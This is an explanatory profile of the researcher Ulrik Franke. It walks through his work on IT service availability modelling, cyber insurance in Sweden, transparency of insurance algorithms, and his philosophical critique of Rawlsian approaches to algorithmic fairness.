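# Ulrik Franke: from IT reliability and cyber insurance to the philosophy of AI

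## Who is Ulrik Franke, and what was his doctorate about?

Ulrik Franke is a Swedish engineer and philosopher who studies how organisations and societies depend on information technology. His doctoral thesis was about keeping companies' IT services running, and he went on to work on cyber security and on insurance against IT failures. People who follow AI ethics usually come across him through the articles on the fairness, bias and transparency of automated decisions that he has published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* since 2021. He is also an associate editor of the journal.

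### Degrees and posts

Franke has an MSc in engineering physics and a PhD in industrial information and control systems, both from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He also has an MA from Stockholm University in practical philosophy, which in Sweden means chiefly moral and political philosophy. KTH's list of his publications, *Publikationer av Ulrik Franke*, gives 2012 as the year of his doctorate. It also includes earlier work on how the Swedish Armed Forces could reduce the amount of software they use and on electric cars that feed power back into the grid.

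He was first a senior scientist at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) and then a senior researcher at RISE Research Institutes of Sweden, a state-owned group of institutes that does applied research with companies and public bodies. From 2015 to 2018 he co-chaired a workshop on trends in enterprise architecture research, according to *Ulrik Franke*, his old staff page at RISE. From 2023 to 2025 he was also an adjunct professor at KTH.

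Franke writes in *Ulrik Franke*, his KTH profile as of January 2026, that he is now a senior lecturer at the Swedish Defence University. Some pages, including Digital Futures' *Ulrik Franke*, still list him at RISE, but the KTH profile lists that job as a past one. He remains a docent at KTH, which is a Swedish academic qualification well beyond the doctorate, roughly equivalent to associate professor, but doesn't come with a job. Between these posts, he had guest stays at the insurer Länsförsäkringar, the Swedish Financial Supervisory Authority and an institute for applied mathematics in Naples. He is also a major in the army reserve, and the awards he lists come from NATO's research organisation and the Swedish royal learned societies for the science of war and for naval matters.

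### Availability, and what an outage costs

In *Analysis of enterprise IT service availability*, Franke (2012) took up the practical problem of how companies can keep their IT services running without interruption, and how they can predict how well those services will run next year. Both are difficult because companies keep adding and upgrading systems, hold on to some for decades and rely on outside suppliers for the rest.

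Availability is the share of time in which a service works. Engineers often compute it by dividing the mean time to failure by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to repair. A service that runs for 995 hours between failures and takes five hours to repair has an availability of 99.5%. Over a year, that still allows 1.83 days (43.8 hours) of downtime, according to Google's *Availability Table*, a conversion chart for engineers. An availability of 99.9% allows 8.76 hours.

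The thesis consists of five papers with a common introduction. Paper 1 is about the variance of outage costs, meaning how widely they scatter around their average. IBM's estimates from 1998, which Franke and his co-authors cite, ranged from $89,500 an hour for airline reservations to $6.5 million for brokerage. Within one company, the cost also depends on when the outage happens. A failure of the trading system Saxess on a Sunday night would have cost very little, but when it went down on 4 June 2008, the Nordic and Baltic stock markets closed for five and a half hours and missed transactions worth about 20 billion Swedish kronor.

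An invented example shows why the scatter matters to a manager. Suppose an outage is equally likely to strike in busy hours, when each hour costs 200,000 kronor, or in quiet hours, when it costs nothing. A company with one ten-hour outage a year loses either nothing or two million. With ten separate one-hour outages, the availability and the expected loss of one million are the same, but the chance of losing the full two million falls from one in two to about one in a thousand. If two million would ruin the company, the ten short outages are better, though perhaps not if each restart is itself expensive. A contract that specifies only "99.5% availability" makes no distinction between the two cases.

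### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

To predict availability, one has to know what depends on what. Enterprise architecture is the modelling of an organisation's processes, software and hardware, and of how they depend on each other. An architecture model of an insurer might show that claims handling uses a case system, that the case system needs a database, and that both run on the same server. A model drawn as boxes and arrows helps people discuss the company's IT, but it doesn't calculate availability. Paper 2 of the thesis makes that calculation possible by extending architecture models with fault trees and Bayesian networks, two established techniques from reliability engineering.

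A fault tree starts with an event to avoid, such as "claims handling is down", and works backwards through logical gates to the failures that can cause it. If two components each work 99% of the time and fail independently, a service that needs both works 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time and is down for about 174 hours a year. A service that needs only one of them stops only when both are down at once, which happens 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time, so it works 99.99% of the time and is down for less than an hour a year.

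The redundant pair reaches 99.99% availability only if its components fail independently. If both share a power supply that works 99.5% of the time, availability drops to about 99.49%, or about 45 hours of downtime a year. Two copies of the same program are even worse, because a bug that crashes one may well crash the other at the same moment.

Bayesian networks can express such shared causes, as well as influences that make an effect more likely without guaranteeing it. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table with its probability under every combination of its causes. The table can show, for example, that a careless routine for software updates makes an outage more likely, whereas a cut cable makes it certain. But with 16 causes that are each present or absent, the table has 65,536 rows, and nobody has the data to fill them.

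### What 50 experts thought

Paper 3 uses a survey to make up for the missing data. Franke and his co-authors searched the research literature for people who had written on the availability or reliability of IT systems, and invited 463 of them to take a web survey that ran for two weeks in January 2010. Ninety-six started the survey and 50 finished it. Of those 50, 33 worked at universities, 12 in private industry and five at research institutes.

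The survey covered 16 factors from a standard handbook on high availability. For each factor, the experts imagined all the company systems currently down and guessed what share of them would be up if that factor had been at the level of best practice. They also rated their certainty, from "I have no idea" to almost completely certain. The researchers discarded the "no idea" answers and weighted the rest by certainty. For the physical environment (electricity, cooling, cabling), the weighted answers peaked between 5 and 10%, with somewhat more support just above that interval than just below it, and the researchers settled on 8.2%. Most of the answers behind that figure were given with 50% certainty, worded as "I think so".

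Change control, the routine for deciding on and documenting changes to a running system, scored highest. The monitoring of components and the handling of requirements and procurement were close behind. Redundant storage scored lowest, at 2.8%. These scores measure room for improvement, not importance. The question was about systems that are down today, so a factor that most companies already manage well will score low however vital it is. The experts may have thought that companies have their storage in order.

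To combine the 16 numbers the researchers used a shortcut known as a leaky Noisy-OR gate. It treats every neglected factor as having its own independent chance of bringing the system down, so that 16 numbers do the work of 65,536. The "leak" is one further number for all the causes that nobody listed. Availability is then

A = (1 − αp₀) × ∏ ((1 − αpᵢ) / (1 − αp₀))

where the product runs over the factors that fall short of best practice, pᵢ is the experts' number for a factor and p₀ is the leak, which the researchers set at 1%. The scaling number α is there because the experts judged only systems that were down, while a manager wants to know about a system that mostly works. One picks the α that makes the formula return the availability the system has today. Then one strikes the improved factor from the product and calculates again.

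A hypothetical service with 99.5% availability is down 43.8 hours a year. Its data, storage and infrastructure redundancy follow best practice and its other 13 factors fall short, the same pattern as in a fictitious system that Franke and his co-authors use. The fitted α is about 0.00293. If the company brings requirements and procurement up to best practice, and that factor has an illustrative strength of 25%, the term to remove is (1 − 0.00293 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.00293 × 0.01), or 0.9993. Dividing 0.995 by this term gives an availability of 99.57%, which cuts downtime by six hours a year, to about 37.7. The same improvement to the physical environment, whose strength the experts put at 8.2%, saves less than two hours.

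The formula also produces figures that deserve suspicion. If all 13 factors are raised to best practice, the predicted downtime falls from 43.8 hours to 15 minutes a year, and those 15 minutes come entirely from the leak. The researchers set the leak at 1% because no more than two of the 50 experts had named the same missing factor, and because the leak should be smaller than the weakest factor on the list. These reasons are sensible, but the researchers didn't measure the leak, and a leak of 2% would roughly double the remaining downtime.

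The independence assumption is also weak. Backups, for instance, matter only once something else has gone wrong, so their effect depends on the other factors. Franke and his co-authors concede this but defend the assumption as a first approximation, and they leave the correction to whoever can collect enough data from real systems.

The model seems most useful for comparing ways to spend a budget. In one of the researchers' examples, information has to pass through three systems in a row, with availabilities of 97%, 99.5% and 98%, giving a combined availability of 94.585%. Running three copies of the middle system raises this only to 95.06%, about the same as if that system never failed, because the other two are the weak ones. Improving the routines for the first and last systems instead raises it to 95.546%. The best plan in the example reaches 97.363% by adding a second copy of both the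 middle and last systems and improving requirements work for the first. A manager who looked only at the architecture diagram, or only at the routines, would miss this plan. The costs in the example are invented, and the calculation again assumes that redundant copies fail independently.

### From 16 factors to 14, and the test against real systems

Paper 4 returns to the structure of the architecture, combining fault trees with ArchiMate, a standard notation for drawing enterprise architectures, to estimate the availability of a whole service from its parts. In five case studies, the estimates of annual downtime were all within eight hours of the actual values. The article in KTH's list that appears to match has Per Närman as its first author and "stakeholder interviews" in its title, so here too part of the input seems to have come from what people in the companies remembered or believed.

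An error of eight hours is less than a tenth of a percent of the 8,760 hours in a year. For a service with 99.5% availability, it is a little under a fifth of the annual downtime, so the estimate would be decent for planning. For a service with 99.9% availability, the error is nearly as large as the total downtime, and one could hardly use the estimate to distinguish a good year from a bad one.

Paper 5 combines the two lines of work. The architecture model covers the effect of structure, meaning which components the service needs and which have a backup, and the expert model covers the effect of the routines around them. Franke and his co-authors wrote the calculations in a probabilistic version of the Object Constraint Language, a formal language for attaching rules and computations to diagrams, so that software can calculate the prediction from the model.

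First they had to make "best practice" mean something definite. The survey had left the phrase open on purpose, since the experts knew the technical details better than the people asking. An assessor inside a company needs more than that, so the researchers translated every factor into the terms of ITIL, a widely used handbook for running IT services, and had two certified ITIL experts check the result independently. In ITIL's vocabulary two pairs of factors were close to indistinguishable. The researchers merged physical environment with infrastructure redundancy, and data redundancy with storage redundancy, and the 16 factors became 14:

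- physical environment and infrastructure redundancy
- requirements and procurement
- operations
- change control
- the technical solution for backups
- the routines for backups
- data and storage redundancy
- avoiding failures inside applications
- avoiding external services that fail
- network redundancy
- avoiding network failures
- the physical location of equipment
- client programs that survive a server failure
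- monitoring of components

A factor is rarely fully present or fully absent in a company, so the new version accepts grades in between. In the example above, a company that got halfway to best practice in requirements and procurement would gain about three of the six hours. If the model contains no information on a factor, the software uses a value of one half.

The researchers then tried the framework on nine information systems at five companies. For each system, they took a starting level of availability, recorded how the 14 factors had changed from year to year, and predicted the resulting availability. They compared this prediction with the outcome recorded in system logs and suppliers' service agreement reports. They also held a workshop with the companies to discuss whether the method was useful in practice.

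This is a real test, since logs do not depend on anyone's opinion of the model, and many proposals for availability modelling are never tested this way. It can show that people in working companies are able to grade the factors and build the models, and it could have exposed wildly wrong predictions. It cannot show that the experts' numbers are right, because nine systems are too few to check 14 separate strengths, and a prediction may come out well because two wrong strengths cancel. Most services are also probably about as available this year as they were last year, so a model that begins with last year's figure will look fairly accurate even if its 14 factors contribute nothing. The model therefore needs to be compared with a guess that nothing will change, and that comparison is informative only for systems whose routines changed a good deal during the year. The five companies that volunteered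 their logs may not have had many such systems, and they may also have been better run than most.

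## How did he get from cyber security and insurance to AI ethics?

### Cyber situational awareness

The availability models in Franke's thesis help a company plan for the coming year. During an attack or an outage, the people in charge need to understand what is happening in their systems well enough to act on it. Researchers call this understanding cyber situational awareness, and Franke lists it among his main interests.

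Mica Endsley's widely used theory divides situational awareness into three levels. *Designing for Cyber Situational Awareness* describes them as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and judging how things will develop. An operator who sees 4,000 failed logins in an hour has reached the first level. She reaches the second when she realises that somebody is trying stolen passwords on the payroll system, and the third when she works out that Friday's salaries are at risk.

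In *Cyber situational awareness* (2014), Brynielsson and Franke reviewed the research on a subject that many countries featured prominently in their national cyber strategies, but that had no up-to-date systematic review. They searched four leading scientific databases, read 102 articles, sorted them into clusters and described each one briefly. They then discussed the results in relation to both the national strategies and science. The review is mainly useful as an overview of the research. It does not sort the articles by Endsley's levels or compare cyberspace with other domains of military operations.

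The date suggests that this work belongs to Franke's years at the defence research agency FOI, but he continued with the subject afterwards. In 2016 he and Brynielsson published on using cyber defence exercises to gather data about attackers. In a 2018 paper in the research archive CPS-VO, Stefan Varga, Brynielsson and Franke examined what information decision-makers need in a shared picture of a country's cyber situation. They considered both hostile attacks and ordinary management mistakes. Such mistakes were already a large part of the thesis.

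### Why cyber risk is hard to price

A company that monitors its network closely can still suffer an outage it cannot afford. Cyber insurance covers losses from IT failures, data breaches and attacks. A policy may pay for restoring systems and data, income lost while the business can't operate, and claims from people whose data leaked.

Insurers have much shorter records of cyber losses than of house fires, and attackers keep changing their methods. Even what is being insured is unclear. In *Cyberrisker och försäkring*, a presentation for the Swedish insurers' trade association, Karlsson (2019) noted that cyber risk had no definition.

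Customers also know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Franke explained the two classic consequences in a 2019 article for *ERCIM News*, a magazine about computing research. One is moral hazard, as when a car owner drives recklessly because the insurance will pay. The other is adverse selection, as when someone with an ache that no physician can detect has more reason than others to buy cover, so the insurer takes on more risk than it expected. In cyber insurance, the equivalent of the ache might be a backup system the customer has never tested.

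Insurers also face the risk that one attack hits many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing a million kronor. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, and the chance of 20 or more is only about 0.3%. If all the customers instead run the same program, and there is a 1% chance per year that a flaw in it brings them all down together, the expected cost is still ten million kronor a year, but one year in a hundred the insurer owes a billion. The program is a shared point of failure, like the shared power supply in the fault trees, but for a whole market. In July 2021, a single ransomware attack spread through software that many unrelated companies used and closed hundreds of Coop grocery shops in Sweden. In *Att utveckla och implementera cybersäkerhetspolicy*, Franke (2024) uses this attack to show how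 dependent society has become on digital services.

### What Swedish insurers sold, and what buyers worried about

For *The cyber insurance market in Sweden* (2017), Franke interviewed ten insurance companies, two reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and three intermediaries. Together they represented essentially every company that sold cyber insurance in Sweden. The interviews were semi-structured, with prepared questions and room for other topics.

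A typical annual premium was 0.5–1% of the indemnity limit, the most the policy would pay, so ten million kronor of cover cost 50,000 to 100,000 kronor a year. An insurer with no other costs would break even at that price if each customer suffered a full loss once every 100 to 200 years. Interviewing sellers is a good way to find out what they charge, but it is hard to determine from interviews whether the price matches the risk.

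The insurers differed in what they covered. Their business interruption policies also had waiting periods, the first hours of an outage for which the policy paid nothing, and Franke found these long compared with many actual outages. The service with 99.5% availability is down for 43.8 hours a year. Under a hypothetical policy that starts paying after 12 hours, the company would get nothing if that downtime came as ten outages of a little over four hours each, but would be covered for almost 32 hours if it came all at once. Such a policy may suit a company that could survive the short outages but not the long one, though a buyer who has only an availability figure cannot tell whether it does.

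The insurers also set security requirements and turned away customers whose security was too poor. Franke concluded that cyber insurance in practice pushes companies to reduce their risk as well as transferring it to insurers. He has since argued more broadly that better incentives could improve society's cyber security, and the Swedish National Audit Office quoted him on this at length in a 2023 audit.

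He also co-supervised a master's thesis on the neighbouring market, *The Cyber-Insurance Market in Norway* (Friberg, 2018), which covers the sellers and a small sample of maritime buyers. A journal article with the same main title reports that the supply side had grown significantly in two years, although informants still considered Norway the least mature of the four Nordic markets. Insurers used the EU's new data protection law to start conversations with customers, but the law had only a modest effect on the market.

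In *Demand side expectations of cyber insurance*, Franke and Meland (2019) turned from the sellers to the buyers and what they expect of a policy. Franke and Wernberg (2020) then studied what worried such buyers, and found that Swedish manufacturers were more concerned about business interruption than about data breaches, though their overall concern about cyber security was fairly low. The firms had bought technical protection but done much less about continuity plans, staff training and exercises. If the long waiting periods were still in place, these firms would have had to bear the losses from the first hours of an interruption themselves.

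### Banks, attackers and a harder market

In 2021 Varga, Brynielsson and Franke published *Cyber-threat perception and risk management in the Swedish financial sector*. They surveyed and interviewed participants in a large exercise for financial companies and public authorities. In Franke's later summary, the respondents were seldom very interested in information about threats, such as how attackers behave, and concentrated on technical matters. The private companies expected information from the civil contingencies agency, the security service, the police and the financial supervisor.

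Franke connects this to a distinction between a risk perspective, which focuses on building robust systems, and a threat perspective, which focuses on defending against particular adversaries. The risk perspective dominated, at least in this exercise. People who take part in a sector-wide exercise are probably better prepared than most, so indifference is unlikely to explain their low interest in attackers. They may have paid attackers little attention simply because a bank's technicians can repair a server but can do little about a foreign intelligence service.

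The cyber insurance market has changed since these studies. According to *Cyber Insurance After the Ransomware Explosion*, it was a tiny and very profitable niche for two decades, until ransomware, which locks a victim's data until somebody pays, caused huge payouts between 2019 and 2022. Some insurers began to leave the market. The Swedish premiums from 2017 predate those payouts, so they are a poor guide to later prices.

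chamber.no's *Cyber insurance is no longer a niche product* describes common exclusions for war, state cyber operations and failures of external electricity or telecommunications. Events of this kind could hit a great many customers at the same time, so the exclusions leave some of the most dangerous shared causes with the customers. For banks, Finance Sweden's *Threat assessment for Sweden's banks 2026* (2026) reports that extortion increasingly builds on stolen information and identities, and it adds suspected sabotage and dependence on foreign IT suppliers to the list of concerns. A bank that planned today with as little interest in attackers as the respondents of 2021 would be harder to defend.

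### An insurer asks about algorithms

Franke begins the *ERCIM News* article by describing an insurance conference in Copenhagen in February 2018, where an exhibitor advertised that insurance staff were assessing claims 25% faster with IBM's AI system Watson. He saw the appeal, since insurers still did much of their work by hand. But he pointed to signs of racial bias in systems that predict reoffending, and asked how an insurer that relied on machine learning could be sure it treated customers fairly. He writes that such questions prompted the research fund of Länsförsäkringar, the insurer where he has been a guest researcher, to call for proposals.

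The resulting project, which Franke led, had a budget of six million kronor and ran from October 2018 to January 2021, according to RISE's *Transparent algorithms in insurance*. He stayed involved in cyber insurance during the project. In March 2019, he took part in a seminar discussion of its possibilities and challenges with a representative of Länsförsäkringar, which presented its own cyber policy there.

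Old insurance problems came up again in the new project. Transparency can help customers understand their premiums, but it can also help dishonest customers cheat. An insurer that published how its fraud detection works would probably defeat the purpose, so Franke planned to study "selective transparency". He also expected a chief executive, an actuary, a programmer and a car owner to need different explanations of the same system.

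Jacob Dexe, a doctoral student whom Franke co-supervised, was the first author of the project's four main papers up to early 2021. For one of them, he and Franke analysed the AI strategies of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and a second policy document or report from each country. They classified the ethical passages under five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, justice, autonomy and explicability. The Nordic governments had said that countries that manage the risks of AI responsibly will gain an international competitive advantage. In the project's final report, *Transparenta algoritmer i försäkringsbranschen*, Franke (2021) concludes that the documents offer no convincing argument for this. The Swedish documents emphasised economic benefits and contained almost nothing about autonomy.

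*Towards Increased Transparency with Value Sensitive Design* (2020), by Dexe, Franke and two colleagues, examined whether value sensitive design could help increase transparency in practice. Designers using this method consider human values such as privacy and trust from the start. The researchers tried one of its tools, a deck of cards with questions about stakeholders, values and long-term effects, in two small trials. In one, the audience at an event on financial markets answered four questions electronically. In the other, five members of an industrial research project used the cards in a two-hour workshop. The cards got people to reflect on values, but the researchers saw no guarantee that this would lead to transparency, and suggested adding a card about transparency. Neither trial compared the cards with an ordinary discussion, so it's unclear how much the cards themselves contributed.

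Dexe, Franke and Alexander Rad examined whether insurers wanted to be transparent in a study published in 2021. They interviewed eight managers at four companies that together held 45–50% of the Swedish property insurance market, and sent a short questionnaire to 200 Länsförsäkringar employees who had taken a course on AI. Of the 71 who answered, 74% thought that transparency could be an advantage and one person thought that it could not. The managers mostly agreed, but found it hard to explain how the advantage would arise, and most of the companies had no strategy for it. The managers said that transparency was limited by legal requirements, information that is too difficult to explain, and business secrets. One manager argued that fully individual premiums would undermine the sharing of risk on which insurance rests.

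AI was not yet part of these companies' core business, so the managers were partly talking about a future problem. There was some sign that customers wanted transparency. In a survey of about a thousand Swedes, 63% said they would consider switching to a more transparent digital service, and 47% of those, or about 30% of all respondents, would do so even at a higher price. Franke warns that what people say in surveys often differs a good deal from what they do.

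### What happened when customers asked

The most direct test concerned the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information" about the logic behind automated decisions that use their personal data. Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance*, had volunteers send their own home insurers identically worded requests asking how they set the premium. The requests went to seven companies, which together had 90–95% of the Swedish market, in the winter of 2018–2019.

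The answers took from about two hours to more than two months to arrive, and ranged from about 50 to about 600 words. Six companies mentioned the customer's address and five mentioned age, but no factor appeared in all seven answers. Only one company mentioned the deductible and the sum insured, although any serious home insurance price has to depend on both. That company named all eleven kinds of information in the researchers' table, while another named just two. Only two companies explained how they used any of the factors.

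In Franke's assessment, the slowest company broke the law because it didn't tell the customer about the delay within a month. It is harder to decide whether the other answers were "meaningful" in the legal sense. Each company received only one request, so some of the variation may also be due to which employee replied. Dexe, Franke and colleagues (*Explaining automated decision-making*, 2022) extended the approach to 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, and again found shortcomings and omissions. They also noticed that different language versions of the GDPR could lead to different readings of the right.

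### The first philosophy papers

Franke's article on Rawls and algorithmic fairness appeared in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2021, the year the insurance project ended, and his article on two levels of bias followed in 2022. RISE lists both among that project's publications. The Rawls article uses a system for judging insurance claims as an example and refers to the trials with the cards. The final report from early 2021 lists neither article among the project's publications and unfinished manuscripts, which suggests that he wrote them late in the project or after it.

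His published account explains why the project began, but not why he started writing philosophy. The dates and topics suggest that the insurance questions led him there. His degree in practical philosophy must have made the step easier, and the project's reference group included the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff. He also kept working on the older subjects. In 2023, when he published *Algorithmic Fairness, Risk, and the Dominant Protective Agency*, a commentary on fairness measures for insurers, he spent half his working time at the Swedish Financial Supervisory Authority, studying how it makes cyber security policy.

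## Can Rawls's theory of justice make algorithms fair?

Computer scientists who need a definition of fairness often take one from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls worked out principles for the main institutions of a society, such as its constitution, courts and economic system. Franke's 2021 article is about what goes wrong when programmers apply the same reasoning to a system that sorts insurance claims or recommends books. He thinks the attempt can work, but only under conditions that people often overlook.

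### Rawls's thought experiment

Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society in what he calls the original position. A veil of ignorance hides from them who they will be, including their class, talents and luck, so nobody can favour their own group. The veil also hides probabilities, so they cannot work out their chance of ending up poor.

Rawls thinks that people in this situation would follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose that in one society a tenth of the people have an income of 10 and the rest have 100, while in another a tenth have 20 and the rest have 40. People following maximin would choose the second society because its poorest members have 20 instead of 10, although its average income is 38 instead of 91.

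This reasoning leads to the difference principle, which requires inequalities to be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, give the example of surgeons, whose high pay can be just if it improves the care that less fortunate people receive, provided they have access to it. In Rawls's theory, equal basic liberties take priority over the difference principle.

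The economist John Harsanyi objected that rational people in the original position would maximise expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They would then often accept a poor worst case for a better average. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, defend the difference principle against a more recent critic, Johan Gustafsson. They reply that he assumes groups should choose as a rational individual does, which already favours utilitarianism.

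### From society to software

Barsotti and Koçer, who both worked at the Dutch bank ING, explain why Rawls appeals to people who build such systems. Computer science has many definitions of fairness, and a critic can argue convincingly against each. Barsotti and Koçer compare this to political philosophy before Rawls, who offered a procedure for choosing among rival ideas of justice.

Hoda Heidari and colleagues expressed the idea mathematically in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018). Training a model normally means searching for the settings that minimise its errors. Heidari and colleagues constrained that search so that the finished model also has to meet fairness criteria inspired by Rawls. Derek Leben had already proposed an algorithm based on maximin for self-driving cars that cannot avoid a collision.

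Barsotti and Koçer apply maximin to errors instead of incomes, so a lender should minimise its model's highest error rate for any group of applicants. They define fairness slightly differently in words, calling a model fair if it doesn't make more systematic errors for one subgroup than for others. These two standards can conflict. If one model has an error rate of 12% for each of two groups, and another has rates of 10% and 4%, equality favours the first model, but maximin favours the second, which has lower error rates for both groups.

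Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *Rawlsian AI fairness loopholes*, criticise the definition of fair technology as technology that performs as well as possible for the least advantaged. They write that AI researchers have adopted it "uniformly", which seems too strong. Binns (2021), in *Egalitarian justice and machine learning*, notes that the usual measures mostly aim to avoid discrimination as the law defines it. Error rates are also a crude measure of what Rawls cared about. Wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly granting one each count as one error, but the consequences for the applicants may be very different.

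### When is extreme caution reasonable?

Rawls recommended maximin for the original position, not for decisions in general. He thought it reasonable there because people don't know the probabilities, have little to gain above the minimum that maximin would secure, and could end up with terrible outcomes under some of the alternatives. Their choice is also irrevocable.

Franke finds the closest parallel in high-level AI governance, such as international conventions, national laws and general principles for developing AI. He cites the debate over whether AI threatens humanity's existence to show how grave the stakes might be, but he takes no side and notes how much the experts disagree. Maximin may suit some of these decisions, especially irreversible ones. Even here, he doubts that there is little to gain, because AI's potential benefits are large.

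According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, maximin also stops being the rational rule if another option has a worst outcome that people could live with. A law that allowed AI diagnosis but guaranteed every patient a second opinion from a doctor might be such an option. It could then be reasonable to prefer that law to a ban, even if the ban had a slightly better worst case.

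Most decisions about algorithms are much smaller than this, and companies revise them all the time. Franke argues that the right attitude to risk varies among them:

- People who buy insurance are averse to risk by definition, so a system for judging their claims should take that into account.
- A useful recommender system takes risks. Someone who has visited ten museums of impressionist paintings may get more from an unfamiliar suggestion than from an eleventh such museum.
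- A robotic vacuum cleaner that has to tell dust from other things makes many cheap decisions, so it can simply aim for the best average.

He also considers a system that picks horses to bet on. If maximin constrained the system, it would always advise against betting, which would avoid losses but make the system useless. It would be better to set a limited budget cautiously and then take risks within it.

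These examples show that maximin is a bad general rule for software, but some of them have little to do with fairness. Franke also uses AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without human examples, to show that a risky design can succeed. Nobody's treatment depended on whether that design worked. Averages can also mislead where fairness does matter. A bank's losses can even out over thousands of mortgage decisions, but an applicant's may not, because she may face only one.

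### Who gets a say?

Rawls has little trouble deciding whom to represent behind the veil of ignorance, because everyone in a society has a stake in its basic institutions. For a single algorithm, somebody has to decide whom to include. Franke calls this a boundary problem and leaves it open.

Franke's main example is software that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. Researchers usually compare the people the software classifies, for instance by checking whether it makes the same errors for men and women. Franke thinks taxpayers and future victims should be represented too, because taxpayers pay for unnecessary imprisonment and victims suffer when a court releases someone dangerous. Likewise, a recruitment system affects the colleagues of the people it selects, and a book recommender affects authors and publishers.

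The deck of cards he and Dexe tried out can help a design team notice people it has forgotten, but it does not determine how much their interests should count. Including more people also changes what maximin implies. The software should probably be lenient if the worst-off person is a wrongly imprisoned man, but strict if that person is the victim of someone a court released.

### The refused insurance claim

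Franke's insurance example shows how much depends on the definition of the least advantaged. He assumes a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, so that there are no separate shareholders to consider. The insurer uses an imperfect system to accept or reject claims. A false negative is a valid claim that the system rejects, and a false positive is an invalid claim that it accepts.

Franke uses symbols, but the problem is easier to see with numbers. Suppose the premium is 100, every loss is 10,000, and the insurer pays accepted claims in full.

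| Customer | Result with insurance | Result without insurance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Makes no claim and has no loss | −100 | 0 |
| Makes a valid claim, which the insurer pays | −100 | −10,000 |
| Makes an invalid claim, which the insurer refuses | −100 | 0 |
| Makes a valid claim, which the insurer refuses | −10,100 | −10,000 |
| Makes an invalid claim, which the insurer pays | +9,900 | 0 |

The worst-off customer has lost 10,000 and also paid for insurance that didn't help. Without insurance, nobody would lose more than 10,000. A crude difference principle would therefore forbid insurance altogether, however rarely the insurer made this mistake.

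Franke considers this conclusion absurd and thinks Rawls would have wanted to avoid it. Rawls's least advantaged are a group within "the normal range" of fortune, which excludes the most extreme cases. Franke therefore suggests leaving out the people the system misclassifies. The others all end up at −100, which they must prefer to a small risk of losing 10,000, since they bought insurance.

This saves the scheme, but it leaves out the customers with most reason to complain about the algorithm. There may be a better solution. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) point out in *Who are the least advantaged?* that Rawls was concerned with the total or average benefit to a group larger than the strictly worst off. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 customers, 100 of them suffer a loss, and it wrongly refuses two valid claims and wrongly pays two invalid ones. A premium of 100 then exactly covers the payouts.

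If the least advantaged are the worst-off 100 customers, their average result without insurance is −10,000. With insurance, the two refused customers end at −10,100 and the other 98 at −100, which averages −300. Insurance then passes the test easily, even with the refused customers included. But the result depends on the size of the group, and insurance fails again if the group contains only the two refused customers.

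### Letting probabilities in

The designers of a claims system usually have to decide how strict it should be. A stricter system refuses more valid claims but pays fewer invalid ones. Franke points out that people behind Rawls's veil could not even discuss this choice properly. Without knowing the probabilities, they couldn't distinguish a system with a hundred times as many false negatives as false positives from one with the opposite ratio.

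If they knew the premiums, maximin could make matters worse. Suppose the insurer above refuses 50 of the 100 valid claims instead of two, and still pays two invalid ones. The premium falls from 100 to 52, so the worst-off customer ends at −10,052 instead of −10,100. Maximin would therefore favour this system, even though it wrongly refuses 25 times as many customers.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had proposed a different starting point in *The Calculus of Consent*. In their version, people can know the probabilities but cannot predict what role they themselves will have in a long series of collective decisions. This is the veil of uncertainty. Franke sees three tenable ways to use the two veils:

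- Use the original position only for high-level AI governance, with a veil of ignorance.
- Use it for detailed decisions as well, with a veil of ignorance for governance and a veil of uncertainty for the details.
- Use a veil of uncertainty for both.

Franke doesn't choose among these options, but he insists that detailed decisions about error rates need probabilities. Rawls lifted the restrictions on knowledge step by step as people moved from general principles to laws and individual cases, so the second option seems the most natural for a Rawlsian. Franke warns, however, against reading Rawls as agreeing with Buchanan and Tullock.

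Knowing the probabilities can leave small groups less protected. Suppose a system treats 1% of customers very badly, and correcting this would leave everyone else slightly worse off. A person behind a veil of ignorance would give great weight to the possibility of belonging to that 1%. Behind a veil of uncertainty, someone who maximises expected utility would weight that possibility at only one in a hundred, and might decide against the correction. Rawls meant ignorance of the probabilities to guarantee impartiality, so without it, something else may have to protect small groups.

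Rawls also tested his principles against firm moral convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, and was prepared to adjust either the principles or the convictions until they agreed. Franke observes that people have far fewer firm convictions about algorithmic fairness, so there is less to test a proposed principle against. He still thinks the original position can be useful, provided people don't expect it to produce fairness automatically.

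### Fair decisions with a worse total

Three years later, Franke (2024) added a more basic objection in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*. Even if each decision satisfies the difference principle, the decisions together may not.

The general problem was already known. Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, had shown that two distributions can each be fair alone but unfair together. Binns had listed "fallacies of composition" among the problems with building principles for a whole society into a classifier. These fallacies assume that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole.

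An online forum post that cites Franke's article illustrates the objection with two students, Dana and Eli, and two rounds of scholarships. In the first round, the committee can give Dana 2 and Eli 5, or give both 2. In the second, it can give Dana 6 and Eli 2, or give both 2. Neither inequality helps the student who gets less, so, according to the post, the difference principle favours equality each time. Both students then end up with 4, whereas the two unequal awards would have given Dana 8 and Eli 7.

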